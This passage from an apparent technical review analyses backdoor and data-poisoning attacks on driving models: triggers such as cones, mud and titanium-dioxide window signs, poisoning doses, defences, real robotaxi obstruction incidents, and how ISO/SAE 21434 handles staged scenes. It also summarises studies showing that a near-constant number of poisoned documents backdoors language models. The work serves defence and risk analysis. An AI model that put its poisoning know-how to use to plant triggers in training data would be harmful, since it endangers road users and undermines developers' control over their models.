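Comparing the sunglasses with the billboards suggests that a network learns a physical cue more readily when it performs poorly without it. The face network had been pretrained on a large collection of faces and recognised clean photographs more than 99% of the time, so the sunglasses could barely improve its accuracy. The traffic-light network was failing on a third of its images, and learning the billboards was a quick way to reduce its errors. A staged scene should therefore be most dangerous in the situations a maker most wants to collect.

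*Narcissus* (2022) reached a similar result with much less poisoned data. It added a pattern to 50 correctly labeled photographs of bullfrogs, 0.05% of a training set, and then displayed the pattern on a phone screen in front of a camera. Only a pattern computed for the purpose made the network classify the camera's images as bullfrogs. A plain white square and random noise had no effect.

Recent attacks on driving systems are more elaborate but assume the attacker has more access. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the movements of other cars in a simulator as the backdoor trigger, so that a car might swerve left when two others overtake it at once. The attacker is a dishonest labelling contractor who alters the recorded actions. At first a single overtaking car also set off the fault, so the researchers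 had to add similar scenes with the correct action to make the backdoor more selective. A roadside attacker would have trouble adding such scenes, but a manufacturer could use the same method as a defence, by adding scenes in which billboards show pictures unrelated to the lights.

In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues poisoned the driving data that engineers use to tune cruise control. A car ahead could then cause a crash in every trial by speeding up and slowing down in a set pattern. The same manoeuvre caused no crashes with a controller tuned on clean data. They assume that the attacker has compromised the data loggers of test cars or an outside data supplier. *Mirage* (2026), a lidar attack that uses correctly labelled samples, also relies on somebody inserting them into the dataset. Research on attacks that work only through the car's surroundings has made little progress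 since 2020.

### Defences since 2020

Research on removing false associations from driving models has moved faster, mostly because such associations also arise by accident. *CausalVAD* (2026) gives the example of training data in which other cars brake mainly at intersections. A planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, may then learn to slow down at every intersection and react late to a braking car elsewhere. The paper proposes retraining the planner with an added module that corrects for such coincidences.

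*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Geely, looks for the problem in a finished planner instead. The method removes one detected object at a time and measures how much the planned path changes. It then compares this change with a score for whether the object could physically matter, based mainly on whether the object is in the car's way or on course to hit it. An object that changes the plan but could not matter is suspect. On an artificial benchmark with known answers, the method achieved an F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) of 0.92, against 0.50 for the next best method.

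The researchers also tested SparseDrive, a published planner, on real recordings. On average, objects that could matter influenced the planned path 9.5 times as much as those that could not, but in some frames an irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one. Ignoring the irrelevant objects changed the usual error measure, the distance between the planned and the recorded path, by less than 0.1 metres. A release test based on that measure would be unlikely to reveal that a planner had learned to respond to a billboard.

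The method would not settle the billboard case, though. A car will not collide with a traffic light on a pole beside the road, so Guo and colleagues' formula scores the light as low as the billboard next to it. Drivers obey the light because the law requires it, so an audit that covers lights would need to include traffic rules.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a defence for robot arms that uses clean demonstrations to learn which parts of the workspace matter for a task, then screens the rest for planted objects. A workbench has few relevant parts and the factory can record clean demonstrations, but a carmaker entering a new town may have no recordings from there that it knows to be clean.

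Statistics on the training data alone also cannot identify the cause, because a backdoor can closely resemble a natural feature. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto photographs of cats without changing the labels, and the trained network then tended to classify any image as a cat when they added a hat. People find a dog beside every green light odd because they know what traffic lights are for.

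A maker can use that knowledge by blanking out or replacing everything except the lamp in test images of a junction and checking that the answer stays the same. This test is easy to run on a traffic-light classifier and would have exposed the billboards' effect at any of the doses that Patel and colleagues tried. It is much harder for a network that drives from video, because most of the scene may legitimately affect what the car does. Asking such a model to explain its decisions is no substitute. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a benchmark of driving models that can answer questions in words, in which accuracy on questions about causes did not correlate with accuracy in predicting the car's path.

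## Backdoor experiments with ordinary road objects

Traffic cones, mud and window signs are cheaper and less conspicuous than billboards synchronized with traffic lights. Two studies from 2025 used these ordinary objects as backdoor triggers, one against software that finds lanes in camera images and the other against software that finds vehicles in lidar data. Both attacks worked on recordings of real objects. But the researchers planted the backdoors by editing the training files and changing the labels, which nobody can do from the roadside.

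### Mud and cones against lane detection

A lane detector marks the lane boundaries in a camera image so that the car can steer between them. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports the first backdoor attack on lane detectors to use real objects. The researchers edited two traffic cones in a particular arrangement into some of the 3,626 training images of TuSimple, a collection of highway recordings, and redrew the lane boundaries in those images. With only 20 such images in the training set, the direction calculated by four kinds of detector was off by 16 to 25 degrees on average when the cones appeared, compared with 1 to 3 degrees for detectors trained on clean data. Accuracy on images without the cones hardly changed. In a test with real cones, a small driverless vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and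 hit roadside trees.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), a team that includes researchers at the carmaker Changan, made the edited images look more natural in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. Their method, DBALD, uses an image generator to paint a small cone or a patch of mud onto the road at the spot where changes affect the detector most. They put these objects into 10% of the training images and falsified the labels of those images by deleting the lanes, moving them sideways by 60 pixels or rotating them by 9 degrees.

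The experiments used four detectors on TuSimple and on CULane, a larger dataset that includes crowded city streets. The table gives the results for mud, averaged over the types of false label.

| Detector | CULane: normal accuracy, clean → poisoned | CULane: attack success | TuSimple: normal accuracy, clean → poisoned | TuSimple: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0% → 74.2% | 76.4% | 96.8% → 95.7% | 90.8% |
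| ADNet | 85.5% → 82.4% | 66.5% | 96.9% → 96.6% | 80.7% |
| SCNN | 69.8% → 68.8% | 70.7% | 93.8% → 92.3% | 93.5% |
| RESA | 79.0% → 77.4% | 73.4% | 96.8% → 96.7% | 95.4% |

Poisoning lowered normal accuracy by at most about three points, and usually by one or two, which a maker could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs. Careful placement of the mud mattered less than expected from the method's design. When the researchers put it at random spots on the road, average success fell by only three points for LaneATT and six for RESA. Size mattered more, with success at 32% for a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and 74% for one of 40 by 40. Someone who leaves an object on a road cannot control how large it appears to a passing camera.

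To test the attack with real objects, Liao and colleagues photographed cones on closed roads by day and night and ran 100 of the images through a LaneATT detector they had poisoned to shift lanes sideways. The attack succeeded on 57% of them. Artificial rain, blur and obstruction lowered this to between 45% and 49%, and the attack succeeded on 62% of 50 images with real mud. They say the attack did worse than in simulation because the detector had never trained on images from these roads. They give no figure for the same roads without cones or mud, so it is unclear how many of the errors the objects caused.

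They also tried several defences:

- Training the poisoned LaneATT detector for another 50 passes over clean data reduced the attack's success from 74% to 64%.
- Removing 400 of the 512 neurons in its final convolutional layer reduced success to 16%, but normal accuracy fell from 74% to 21%.
- A general-purpose model that interprets images flagged 6% of a sample of images with painted cones and 3% of those with mud.
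- Three forensic detectors, which look for traces of editing, each caught fewer than 3% of the poisoned images.

Forensic detectors would be no use at all against a staged scene, because a photograph of a real cone contains no editing to find.

### A window sign against lidar

A lidar detector draws a three-dimensional box around each vehicle, using the distance and brightness of the laser light that comes back. Brightness depends on the material. Polished metal reflects most of the beam away unless the beam hits it almost head-on, while a rough white surface scatters light in every direction, so some always returns to the sensor. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks often failed on real roads because they ignored this difference. They compared several materials and chose titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Their backdoor trigger was a painted plate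 that looked like a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window.

The researchers trained four detectors on KITTI, a public collection of driving data with 3,712 training samples, and poisoned 15% of these, or about 557. To poison a sample, they inserted a simulated sign into its lidar data and shrank or deleted the box around the vehicle. They tested the detectors on about 500 new recordings of a real car with the real sign, taken at various distances and angles.

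With shrunken boxes, the attack's success rate was 94% on VoxelNet and SECOND and 90% on PointPillars, all of which use only lidar, and 96% on MVX-Net, which combines lidar with a camera. Two earlier attacks, adapted to use the same sign, reached 34% to 50% on the lidar-only detectors. Deleting the boxes instead gave 95% on VoxelNet but only 58% on MVX-Net, perhaps because the unaltered camera image still showed the car.

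For shrunken boxes, Chaturvedi and colleagues define success as the proportion by which the box shrinks, not the proportion of cars the detector misses. Mean average precision on the recordings with the sign is a better measure of the damage, and it fell below 10% for all four detectors. On clean data the lidar-only detectors kept a mean average precision of about 90%, but without a figure for unpoisoned versions, it is unclear how much the attack reduced normal accuracy. The researchers tested no defences.

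Signs made with copper triggered the backdoor in MVX-Net 78% of the time and aluminium ones 37%, but similar signs on plain paper still triggered it about half the time. If ordinary paper signs trigger it that often, a maker may be able to find the backdoor by testing cars that happen to have signs in their rear windows.

Simulating the pigment also mattered less than the argument implies. Assigning random brightness values to the simulated sign gave 92% success on MVX-Net, against 96% with the physical model. A staged scene would need no simulation, since the maker's own sensor would record the real material. The difficulty for a roadside attacker is the labelling step.

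### Who writes the labels

Zhao and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by whether they change labels, inputs or both, and place most backdoor attacks in the group that changes both. All three experiments with road objects belong to that group.

| Study | Write access to the data | Altered labels | What else the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Yes, as a dishonest data supplier or labelling company | Yes; in a second version, editing hides the mismatch | Nothing about the detector, though the second version needs the image-resizing method |
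| Liao and colleagues | Yes, to the original training set | Yes | Which detector the maker will use |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Yes, to a public dataset that the maker downloads | Yes | The wavelength of the lidar |

If someone leaves cones beside a real road and a passing car records them, an honest labeller draws the lane where it is. The detector learns from the recording that lanes stay in place when cones appear, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Likewise, an honest labeller gives a car with the special sign in its window a full-sized box, and the detector learns to recognise cars with that sign.

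A short calculation shows how strongly correct labels work against the attack. Of all the training scenes that contain the cones, let a share f have a label that moves the lane by d pixels, and let the rest have correct labels. If the detector moves its answer by x pixels whenever it sees the cones, with x between 0 and d, its average error on these scenes is

(1 − f)·x + f·(d − x) = f·d + (1 − 2f)·x

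LaneATT trains on an error of this type. If f is below one half, the error grows with x, so the detector does best by ignoring the cones. If f is above one half, it does best by moving the lane the full distance. Other detectors may train on the square of the error, and they do best at x = f·d. False labels on 10% of the cone scenes would then move the lane by 6 pixels instead of the full 60. If all the labels are correct, f is zero and both kinds of detector do best by ignoring the cones. The calculation assumes that the detector treats all cone scenes alike, but it shows why a few labelling mistakes are not enough to create the backdoor.

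Experiments on image classifiers support this. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, a 2019 paper on poisoning with correct labels, reports that a standard backdoor attack fails when every label is right, because the model can classify the picture from its ordinary content without the added cue. Attackers then have to edit the image to make its ordinary content harder to use. *Mirage* makes the same comparison for detectors and says that an attacker who can forge the annotation can teach the false association directly. The billboards in the traffic-light experiment worked with correct labels partly because the network was bad at recognizing the unfamiliar lamps, but a detector has no such difficulty with lane markings beside a cone.

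Han and colleagues' attack works even when labellers are honest, but it requires editing image files. Training software usually shrinks images before the detector sees them. They altered the pixels so that an image showed one road at full size and a different road, with cones, after shrinking. The labeller marked the first road correctly, but the detector was trained to apply those labels to the second. Han and colleagues point out that a defender could catch this by inspecting the resized images. A car's camera will not produce such an image by filming a staged scene.

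#### When an automatic labeller might not help

Cones beside a clearly marked lane should not confuse an automatic labeller. For the attack to work, a scene would have to deceive the labeller and also contain a cue that the next detector can learn. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) analyses how attackers can influence labels through the image alone when a model's own predictions serve as labels.

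A second possibility is that the labelling model already has a backdoor. Chaturvedi and colleagues assume that the attacker poisons a public dataset, which a maker might use to train its labelling model rather than the detector in its cars. A real sign in a rear window would then cause the labelling model to draw a shrunken box, and the recording would enter the next training set with a false label. The attacker would need write access to the public dataset but not to the maker's own files. The published experiments don't test this chain.

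Human spot checks can easily miss a small number of staged recordings. If 100 staged recordings have false labels and people check a random 1% of all labels, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that they see none of the false ones. Checking scenes where two different labelling models disagree would be a better use of their time, unless the models share the same fault.

Like a network trained on human driving, a trajectory predictor needs no labeller. It learns from recordings how other road users move, and the correct answer in training is what each of them did next. Even a staged manoeuvre really happened, so a labeller would have nothing to correct. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) shows that such models can learn backdoors that standard performance measures do not reveal, and recommends inspecting the dataset by hand. The attacker in that study inserts the pattern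 into the training data, but a driver can perform a manoeuvre in front of a recording car without touching any files.

Models that predict video are harder for an attacker on the road to poison. *BadDreamer* (2026) poisoned a model that predicts future camera frames, so that a particular cue made it predict a clear road and the planner did not steer around the danger. The attack left all the recorded driving actions unchanged, but it required altered video sequences in the training data, because a solid obstacle on a real road does not vanish from the next frame.

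### Share or number of poisoned examples

Poisoning 10% or 15% of a training set is far beyond the reach of someone at the roadside. In the worked example of selection, staged clips made up 1% of the new batch and about 0.01% of all the training data. Both research teams also tried smaller doses, with these success rates:

| Share poisoned | Mud, LaneATT | Mud, RESA | Window sign, VoxelNet | Window sign, MVX-Net |
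|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | 68% | – | – |
| 3% | 72% | 75% | – | – |
| 5% | 74% | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 10% | 74% | 77% | 90% | 69% |
| 15% | 73% | 76% | 94% | 96% |

The lane attack came close to its maximum effect with very little poisoned data. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the LaneATT detector followed false lanes about as accurately as it followed real lanes on clean images, 74% in both cases, so the attack had little room to improve. At 1%, its accuracy on false lanes was already 64%. The lidar attack needed more poisoned data, and on MVX-Net most of the gain came between 10% and 15%. In *CIS-BA* (2025), where the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, success in fooling an object detector levelled off once the poisoned share exceeded 0.9%.

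In absolute terms, the poisoned examples are few. Liao and colleagues equate 1% with 177 images, which implies that they trained on about 17,700 images, a fifth of CULane's training set. Five per cent of KITTI's training samples is about 186. Someone beside a busy road could plausibly cause that many recordings to be made. It therefore matters a great deal whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned examples or their number. These experiments don't show which, because the researchers kept the size of the dataset fixed, so raising the share also raised the number.

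#### Evidence from language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The training data for the largest models included more than 20 times as much clean text as that for the smallest. They mixed into each training set 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a particular phrase was followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

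At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern also held for fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained a finished model further on a smaller dataset. This is closer to what a carmaker does with field data. When they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned ones still mattered most. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors.

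The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs varies by task. In *SilentCall* (2026), 161 training runs on a language model that operates software tools produced no working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Clean data kept the backdoor inactive when the cue was absent. In 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean as poisoned examples, the backdoor misfired on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. An attacker who adds too much poisoned data relative to clean data therefore risks a backdoor that misfires often enough to be noticed.

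Experiments on models that match images to text give the idea some support beyond language models. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports that attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off. The attack needed more poisoned samples in a noisier collection of images and captions than in a cleaner one, and camera data from a fleet is also noisy.

#### Why the finding may not carry over to cars

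A nonsense phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training text, so more clean text adds nothing that contradicts the poisoned documents. The share f in the calculation above counts only scenes with the cue, so adding scenes without it doesn't change f. This fits the language results, and it would also apply to an unusual object such as the painted mud, which had no counterpart in the original lane images. By contrast, a bigger dataset dilutes the poison when the cue is a common object such as a cone. Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in only 129 of the clean images, but a large fleet passes roadworks every day, and each correctly labelled recording of cones there lowers f.

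Recordings of a staged scene also vary much more than copies of a phrase. Distance, weather and traffic change how the object looks, as the weak results for small patches of mud suggest. It is also unclear how to count the recordings. A ten-second clip contains hundreds of frames, but they are nearly identical and may teach the model little more than a single frame would. The artificial copies that makers add to their data complicate the count further, and *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) considers attackers who rely on these copies to multiply poisoned lidar samples.

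The lane detectors are also much smaller than the language models, sharing a network with roughly 20 million weights, about a thirtieth as many as the smallest language model in the study. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean data. Driving models small enough to run in a car may not have this advantage. The researchers also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples, and moving a lane in response to an object is a different task from producing gibberish after a phrase.

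Researchers could settle much of this by keeping 177 poisoned lane images fixed while increasing the clean set from 17,700 to several hundred thousand, once with an object that is rare on roads and once with ordinary cones.

Even if an attack needed only a constant number of poisoned samples, the attacker's main obstacle would still be getting them into the training set. Anthropic makes this point in its account of the language study, noting that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. Similarly, a scene beside a busy road can produce many recordings until the maker caps the number from each place. But if the labels are correct, every additional recording of cones beside a properly marked lane makes the attack on the lane detector less likely to work.

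## Staged scenes and manipulated feedback outside the laboratory

Both teams that tested ordinary road objects had to edit training files to plant their backdoors. On public streets, people without access to any files have been arranging scenes for automated cars for several years. Most of them wanted to stop a car, and they could see at once whether they had succeeded.

### Cones, blocked driveways and eggs

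In 2023 an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in San Francisco. The cars flashed their lights and stayed still until someone removed the cone. The group objected to the city being used as a testing ground, and began its campaign before a state commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, carry passengers at all hours. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports dozens of incidents over a few months. Waymo then had about 100 cars on the road at a time, and Cruise up to 300.

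Waymo called stopping its cars with cones vandalism and said it would notify the police, in a statement that flyingpenguin's *Trivial Hacks Disable Driverless Taxi Infrastructure* reproduces. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little effect on its fleet. Company crews could reach a stranded car within ten minutes, according to Mission Local, whose reporter spent a night following the group that placed the cones. Neither company told KQED why a cone stops the car, and KQED's report does not mention training. In August, Waymo (2023) wrote that its software can learn from road events across the entire fleet, but that general claim does not show whether the software learned from the cones.

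Others have jumped in front of driverless cars to test them. Herger (2026) reports in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, had a series of videos of people doing this to Cruise's cars, and that someone challenged a Tesla Cybercab in September 2026. Herger suspects that alcohol explains some of this behavior. These recordings are unlikely to harm a model trained on them, because the correct label is "pedestrian" and the correct response is to brake.

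Neighbours of two Waymo charging lots in Santa Monica had a more practical motive. Beeping and flashing lights kept them awake, and by early 2025 some were blocking arriving cars with cones, with their own cars or by standing in the way, which they called "stacking the Waymos". Waymo called the police at least six times and asked for a restraining order against one resident, but a judge refused, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica shooting is the latest violent incident involving Waymo's vehicles*. It is unclear how many people took part. Waymo's evidence in court included a group chat named the "stacking committee", but The Samohi, a student newspaper, reports reliable proof against only one member. In July 2026 the city won an injunction that paused overnight work at the lots. An appeal court suspended the injunction in August while considering Waymo's request for a longer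 stay, according to City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal Temporarily Stays Waymo Injunction* (2026).

The latest case is in Denver, where Waymo started its service in September 2026. A man in a silver Toyota Corolla stops in front of its cars, traps them with cones, and throws eggs. Waymo counts at least 30 episodes, and its investigator reported seven of them to the police, all apparently the work of the same man, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which reposts a press report. Nobody has identified him. In *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, Tangermann (2026) suggests that he may resent driverless taxis, since the Corolla belongs to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers. Waymo took the affected cars out of service for a time and spent about $2,000 on cleaning. Prosecutors saw no damage and therefore no crime,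 though officials are still investigating, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. None of the three accounts mentions model training.

The Denver recordings would stand out in a data loop because a car surrounded by cones has stopped for a long time in an odd place. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so 30 episodes come to less than one per million miles. They could still be a large share of the recordings in which somebody sets cones around a stopped car. Most of the others would show road crews or police closing a street. If a manufacturer used the Denver recordings to train its cars to escape from a ring of cones, the cars might also learn to drive through real closures, and the man with the eggs would have poisoned the model unintentionally.

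### Live readings and learned models

A cone on the bonnet stops the car without changing its model. Members of the public have manipulated other systems too, sometimes distorting only a live reading and sometimes changing the model.

In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulled a handcart holding 99 second-hand smartphones through nearly empty streets. Google Maps estimates traffic partly from phone movements, so it registered the slow cluster as a jam and coloured the streets red. Google replied that it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in some countries, but not yet wagons. The false jam depended on the phones being there. Google also uses past traffic to predict journey times, so false readings could in principle enter a model's training data, but one walk would have very little effect among months of real traffic.

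Riley Walz, a San Francisco prankster, targeted Waymo's dispatch system in a similar way. SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street in Prankster's DDoS Attack* (2025) describes how about 50 people went to a dead-end street at dusk in July 2025 and all ordered a Waymo. According to Walz in The Independent, the cars left after about ten minutes, each no-show cost $5, and Waymo switched off rides within two blocks until the morning. The prank affected where Waymo sent its cars, not how they drove.

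Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, is a mixed example of manipulated feedback. Microsoft blamed Tay's offensive posts on a coordinated attack by some users, but some of the posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed, which required no learning.

The clearest example of an attack on the learning itself comes from Gmail's spam filter. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who then led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that groups of spammers had used Gmail's "not spam" button to report huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, in addition to the mass mailings that NIST describes. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He advised developers to limit how much of the training data a small group of users can supply, and to test each new classifier against the previous one and against a fixed set of examples that it must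 get right.

| Case | What outsiders supplied | What they affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cones around robotaxis, 2023–2026 | Real objects | The car's behaviour while the cones were there |
| Weckert, 2020 | Locations of 99 phones | The live traffic map |
| Walz, 2025 | About 50 ride orders | The live dispatch of cars |
| Tay, 2016 | Messages | Partly the model, partly a function that repeated text |
| Gmail, 2017–2018 | False "not spam" reports | The filter's training data |

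Unlike a person at the roadside, the spammers wrote the labels themselves. Tesla's customers can also supply labels through their driving, so Bursztein's limit on each small group of users applies directly to them. Waymo's passengers can influence only which scenes the company examines.

### The record on driving

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) states that no poisoning incident on the road was known from the media or earlier research. It also ranks each published attack by how close it has come to real traffic. Level II means that researchers showed a vulnerability on a task relevant to driving, level III that they showed it in a vehicle or similar testbed, and level IV that it affected a car on the road. Five of the six entries for poisoning and backdoors are at level II. The sixth, the attack that uses traffic cones against lane detectors, is at level III because the team tested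 it on a small driverless vehicle.

The review covers nothing after 2024, and Waymo's fleet has grown greatly since then. The incidents in Santa Monica and Denver add no poisoning case, since their reported effects were blocked cars, noise and cleaning bills.

According to the review, a model whose general performance has suffered from poisoning is unlikely to get into production, but backdoors are easy to overlook. If no car on the road has ever shown such a loss of performance, ordinary release testing may be enough to explain why. The absence of known backdoors is harder to interpret, because testing could have missed them.

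### Why nobody has reported a case

Poisoning may be a poor way to achieve what most people want from a staged scene. A cone works within seconds, whereas a staged scene meant for the training set must pass selection, labelling and testing, and the attacker sees no result until a later software update, if ever. People angry at robotaxis also have quicker ways to show it. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set a Waymo on fire, and that June prosecutors charged a man with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos, according to Santa Monica Daily Press. Direct attacks can even get robotaxis taken off some streets for a while. Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared* reports that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, withdrew cars from parts of San Francisco during protests.

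Spammers repeatedly tried to poison a spam-filtering model. They had money at stake and could test the filter at any time by sending messages to their own accounts. No comparable business profits from making a car misread a junction.

This accounts well for protesters, pranksters and sleepless neighbours. It is less convincing for an attacker, such as a hostile government, who wants a whole fleet to share a fault of unknown cause. Such an attacker might accept a long wait and would have good reason to keep quiet.

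The other explanation is that a successful attack would look like an ordinary performance problem. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* reports that many AI engineers regard inputs that fool a model as a performance issue more than a security one, and that people generally assume real-world failures of vision systems are benign. Crash investigators are not well placed to correct that assumption, because they often need the manufacturer's help to obtain the recorded data and special software to read it, and many have no training in automated driving. The manufacturer's own engineers, working under ISO 21448, can identify a triggering condition without asking whether someone arranged it.

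Most of the known manipulations came to light because the people behind them wanted an audience. Weckert published a video, and Walz posted about the prank three months after it happened. One copy of Safe Street Rebel's video drew more than three million views in two days, according to SFist's *Pranksters Claim They Can Stop Self-Driving Cars With Orange Cones* (2023). The man in Denver seeks no publicity, but he works in front of a car covered in cameras. A poisoner who parked a van by a crossing would also be recorded, but nothing in the footage would look wrong.

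A simple model shows how little the silence can prove. Suppose that n poisoning attacks have succeeded, and that each had an independent probability d of becoming publicly known as an attack. The probability that nobody has heard of any is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If d, the chance that an attack comes to light, is one half, five attacks would all stay hidden about 3% of the time. If d is 2%, they would all stay hidden about 90% of the time. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks that are easy to recognise, but weak evidence against a few that are hard to recognise. Nobody has measured d for driving models.

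The first explanation still seems better for now, mainly because no published experiment has poisoned a driving model from a real roadside with honest labels, and the people known to have staged scenes had other aims. But a maker that leaves poisoning out of its risk analysis because no incidents have been reported is assuming that somebody would have noticed an attack.

### Records that could settle it

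A maker that kept the right records could find out much more about its own models than outsiders can. Suppose a retrained model misses a flashing light at one crossing.

| Record | An ordinary gap in the data | A staged scene |
|---|---|---|
| Place, time and car for each training clip | Few clips from crossings like this one | A run of clips from one place while the maker was collecting there |
| Original video, including the surroundings | Objects near the light vary | The same object, vehicle or person keeps returning |
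| Error rates by place for every model version | Errors at many similar crossings, often in older versions too | Errors that begin with one version and depend on one object |
| Which clips and earlier models went into each version | Removing the local clips does not help | Removing them makes the error disappear |

The last row requires an experiment in which the maker retrains the model without the suspect clips and compares the results. Because training runs differ by chance, the maker needs several models of each kind. If the clips had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that three models trained with them would all do worse than three trained without them, and a 1 in 252 chance with five of each. Teams rarely train that many models to investigate one crossing, so they would probably reserve the test for errors that could kill someone.

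Even a clear result would show only that the clips caused the error, not that someone staged them. A baker who parks a blue van beside the crossing every school morning leaves the same pattern as an attacker. Staff need the original video to judge intent, so a maker that deletes it after labelling loses that evidence. In Denver, investigators had images of the man and his car, which helped them connect separate episodes.

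In the Santa Monica case, the obstruction was obvious but its cause is disputed. Waymo argues that the neighbours' stacking, rather than its own operations, caused much of the congestion and noise that residents complained about. A company has an interest in blaming outsiders for its cars' behaviour, so its records should let an independent investigator check such a claim.

The maker should also log investigations that find no tampering. If it had examined 200 unexplained local errors in this way and found ordinary causes for all of them, the absence of known poisoning would be much stronger evidence against poisoning than it is now.

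## ISO/SAE 21434 and the handling of a staged scene as an attack

An unexplained error at one crossing becomes a security matter only if someone treats it as one. Security staff at carmakers follow ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), published by ISO and the engineering association SAE International. ISO 21448 refers readers to that standard for attacks. The free sample of ISO/SAE 21434 contains the definitions and the requirements for organising a company's security work. It only summarises the clauses on monitoring, incident response and risk assessment, but researchers have described in detail how the standard rates attacks.

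### From a report to a vulnerability

The definitions imply a sequence. Staff collect cybersecurity information that may or may not matter to their cars, then sort it by set criteria, a step called triage. (ISO/SAE calls such a criterion a "trigger", but "triage criterion" avoids confusion with triggering conditions.) Information found to be relevant to a component becomes a cybersecurity event. Staff then look for a weakness behind the event. A weakness that an attacker could exploit is a vulnerability. According to the summaries, the maker responds to incidents, issues updates, and manages vulnerabilities until it ends cybersecurity support for the car.

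The ISO/SAE 21434 process works well for a flaw in a Bluetooth library. Somebody publishes the flaw, the maker checks whether its cars use the library, and engineers write a patch. But nobody has reason to regard a recording of a billboard beside a traffic light as cybersecurity information. The maker could change that by adding a triage criterion such as "an object in field data that changes whenever the correct label changes". The standard requires companies to have rules and processes and mentions triage criteria as one thing they cover, but the sample gives no examples of such criteria.

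The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 could cover the billboard. An attack is a set of deliberate actions that could compromise something of value in the car and so harm a road user. A weakness can be a flaw in an operational process, such as accepting recordings without asking how the scene came about. What the attacker compromises is less clear. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes integrity as data being complete and intact, with no unauthorised or accidental modification. The file with the billboard is intact, and the maker's own engineers changed the model's weights, so on a strict reading nobody has violated the integrity of either. However, under ISO/SAE 21434 the properties worth protecting only "include" confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a maker could add another, such as the independence of its training data from outside influence.

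### Whether the standard reaches the training servers

ISO/SAE 21434 applies to the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, including their components and interfaces. Its basic unit, the item, is the equipment and software in a vehicle that carry out a function such as braking. ISO/SAE says that engineers can consider systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, but that these are out of scope. The standard therefore covers the traffic-light model in the car but not the servers and dataset used to train it.

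That boundary is awkward for machine learning. Gupta and Passerone count the data as one of three attack surfaces of a car's vision system, alongside the model and its input. The scope allows an analyst who starts from the model in the car to trace an attack back through the data, but doesn't require it.

Some other provisions apply to the servers, with different force:

| Provision | What it covers | Effect on a staged billboard |
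|---|---|---|
| Tool management in ISO/SAE 21434 (a requirement) | Tools that can influence a component's cybersecurity, which could include training software | Little: the suggested measures include access control and authentication of the tool |
| Information security in ISO/SAE 21434 (a recommendation) | Storage of the documents that the standard requires | None: the aim is to prevent unauthorised changes to files |
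| UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity (binding where adopted) | Threats to back-end servers, among others | Probably little, unless the maker's own risk assessment includes staged scenes |

Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 attack vectors in the annex to the UN regulation, including attacks on servers, communication channels and update procedures. A carmaker that keeps every intruder out of its servers will still receive the billboard recording, because one of its own cars uploads it.

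The reuse rules in ISO/SAE 21434 provide a better basis for considering data poisoning. A maker must carry out a reuse analysis if it plans to modify an existing component or use it in another operational environment. Retraining modifies the model, and a new town could count as a new environment. ISO/SAE notes that known attacks may have changed since the original development. An analyst therefore has a reason to ask about poisoning before every major retraining, although the public part of the standard does not mention it.

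### One billboard, three standards

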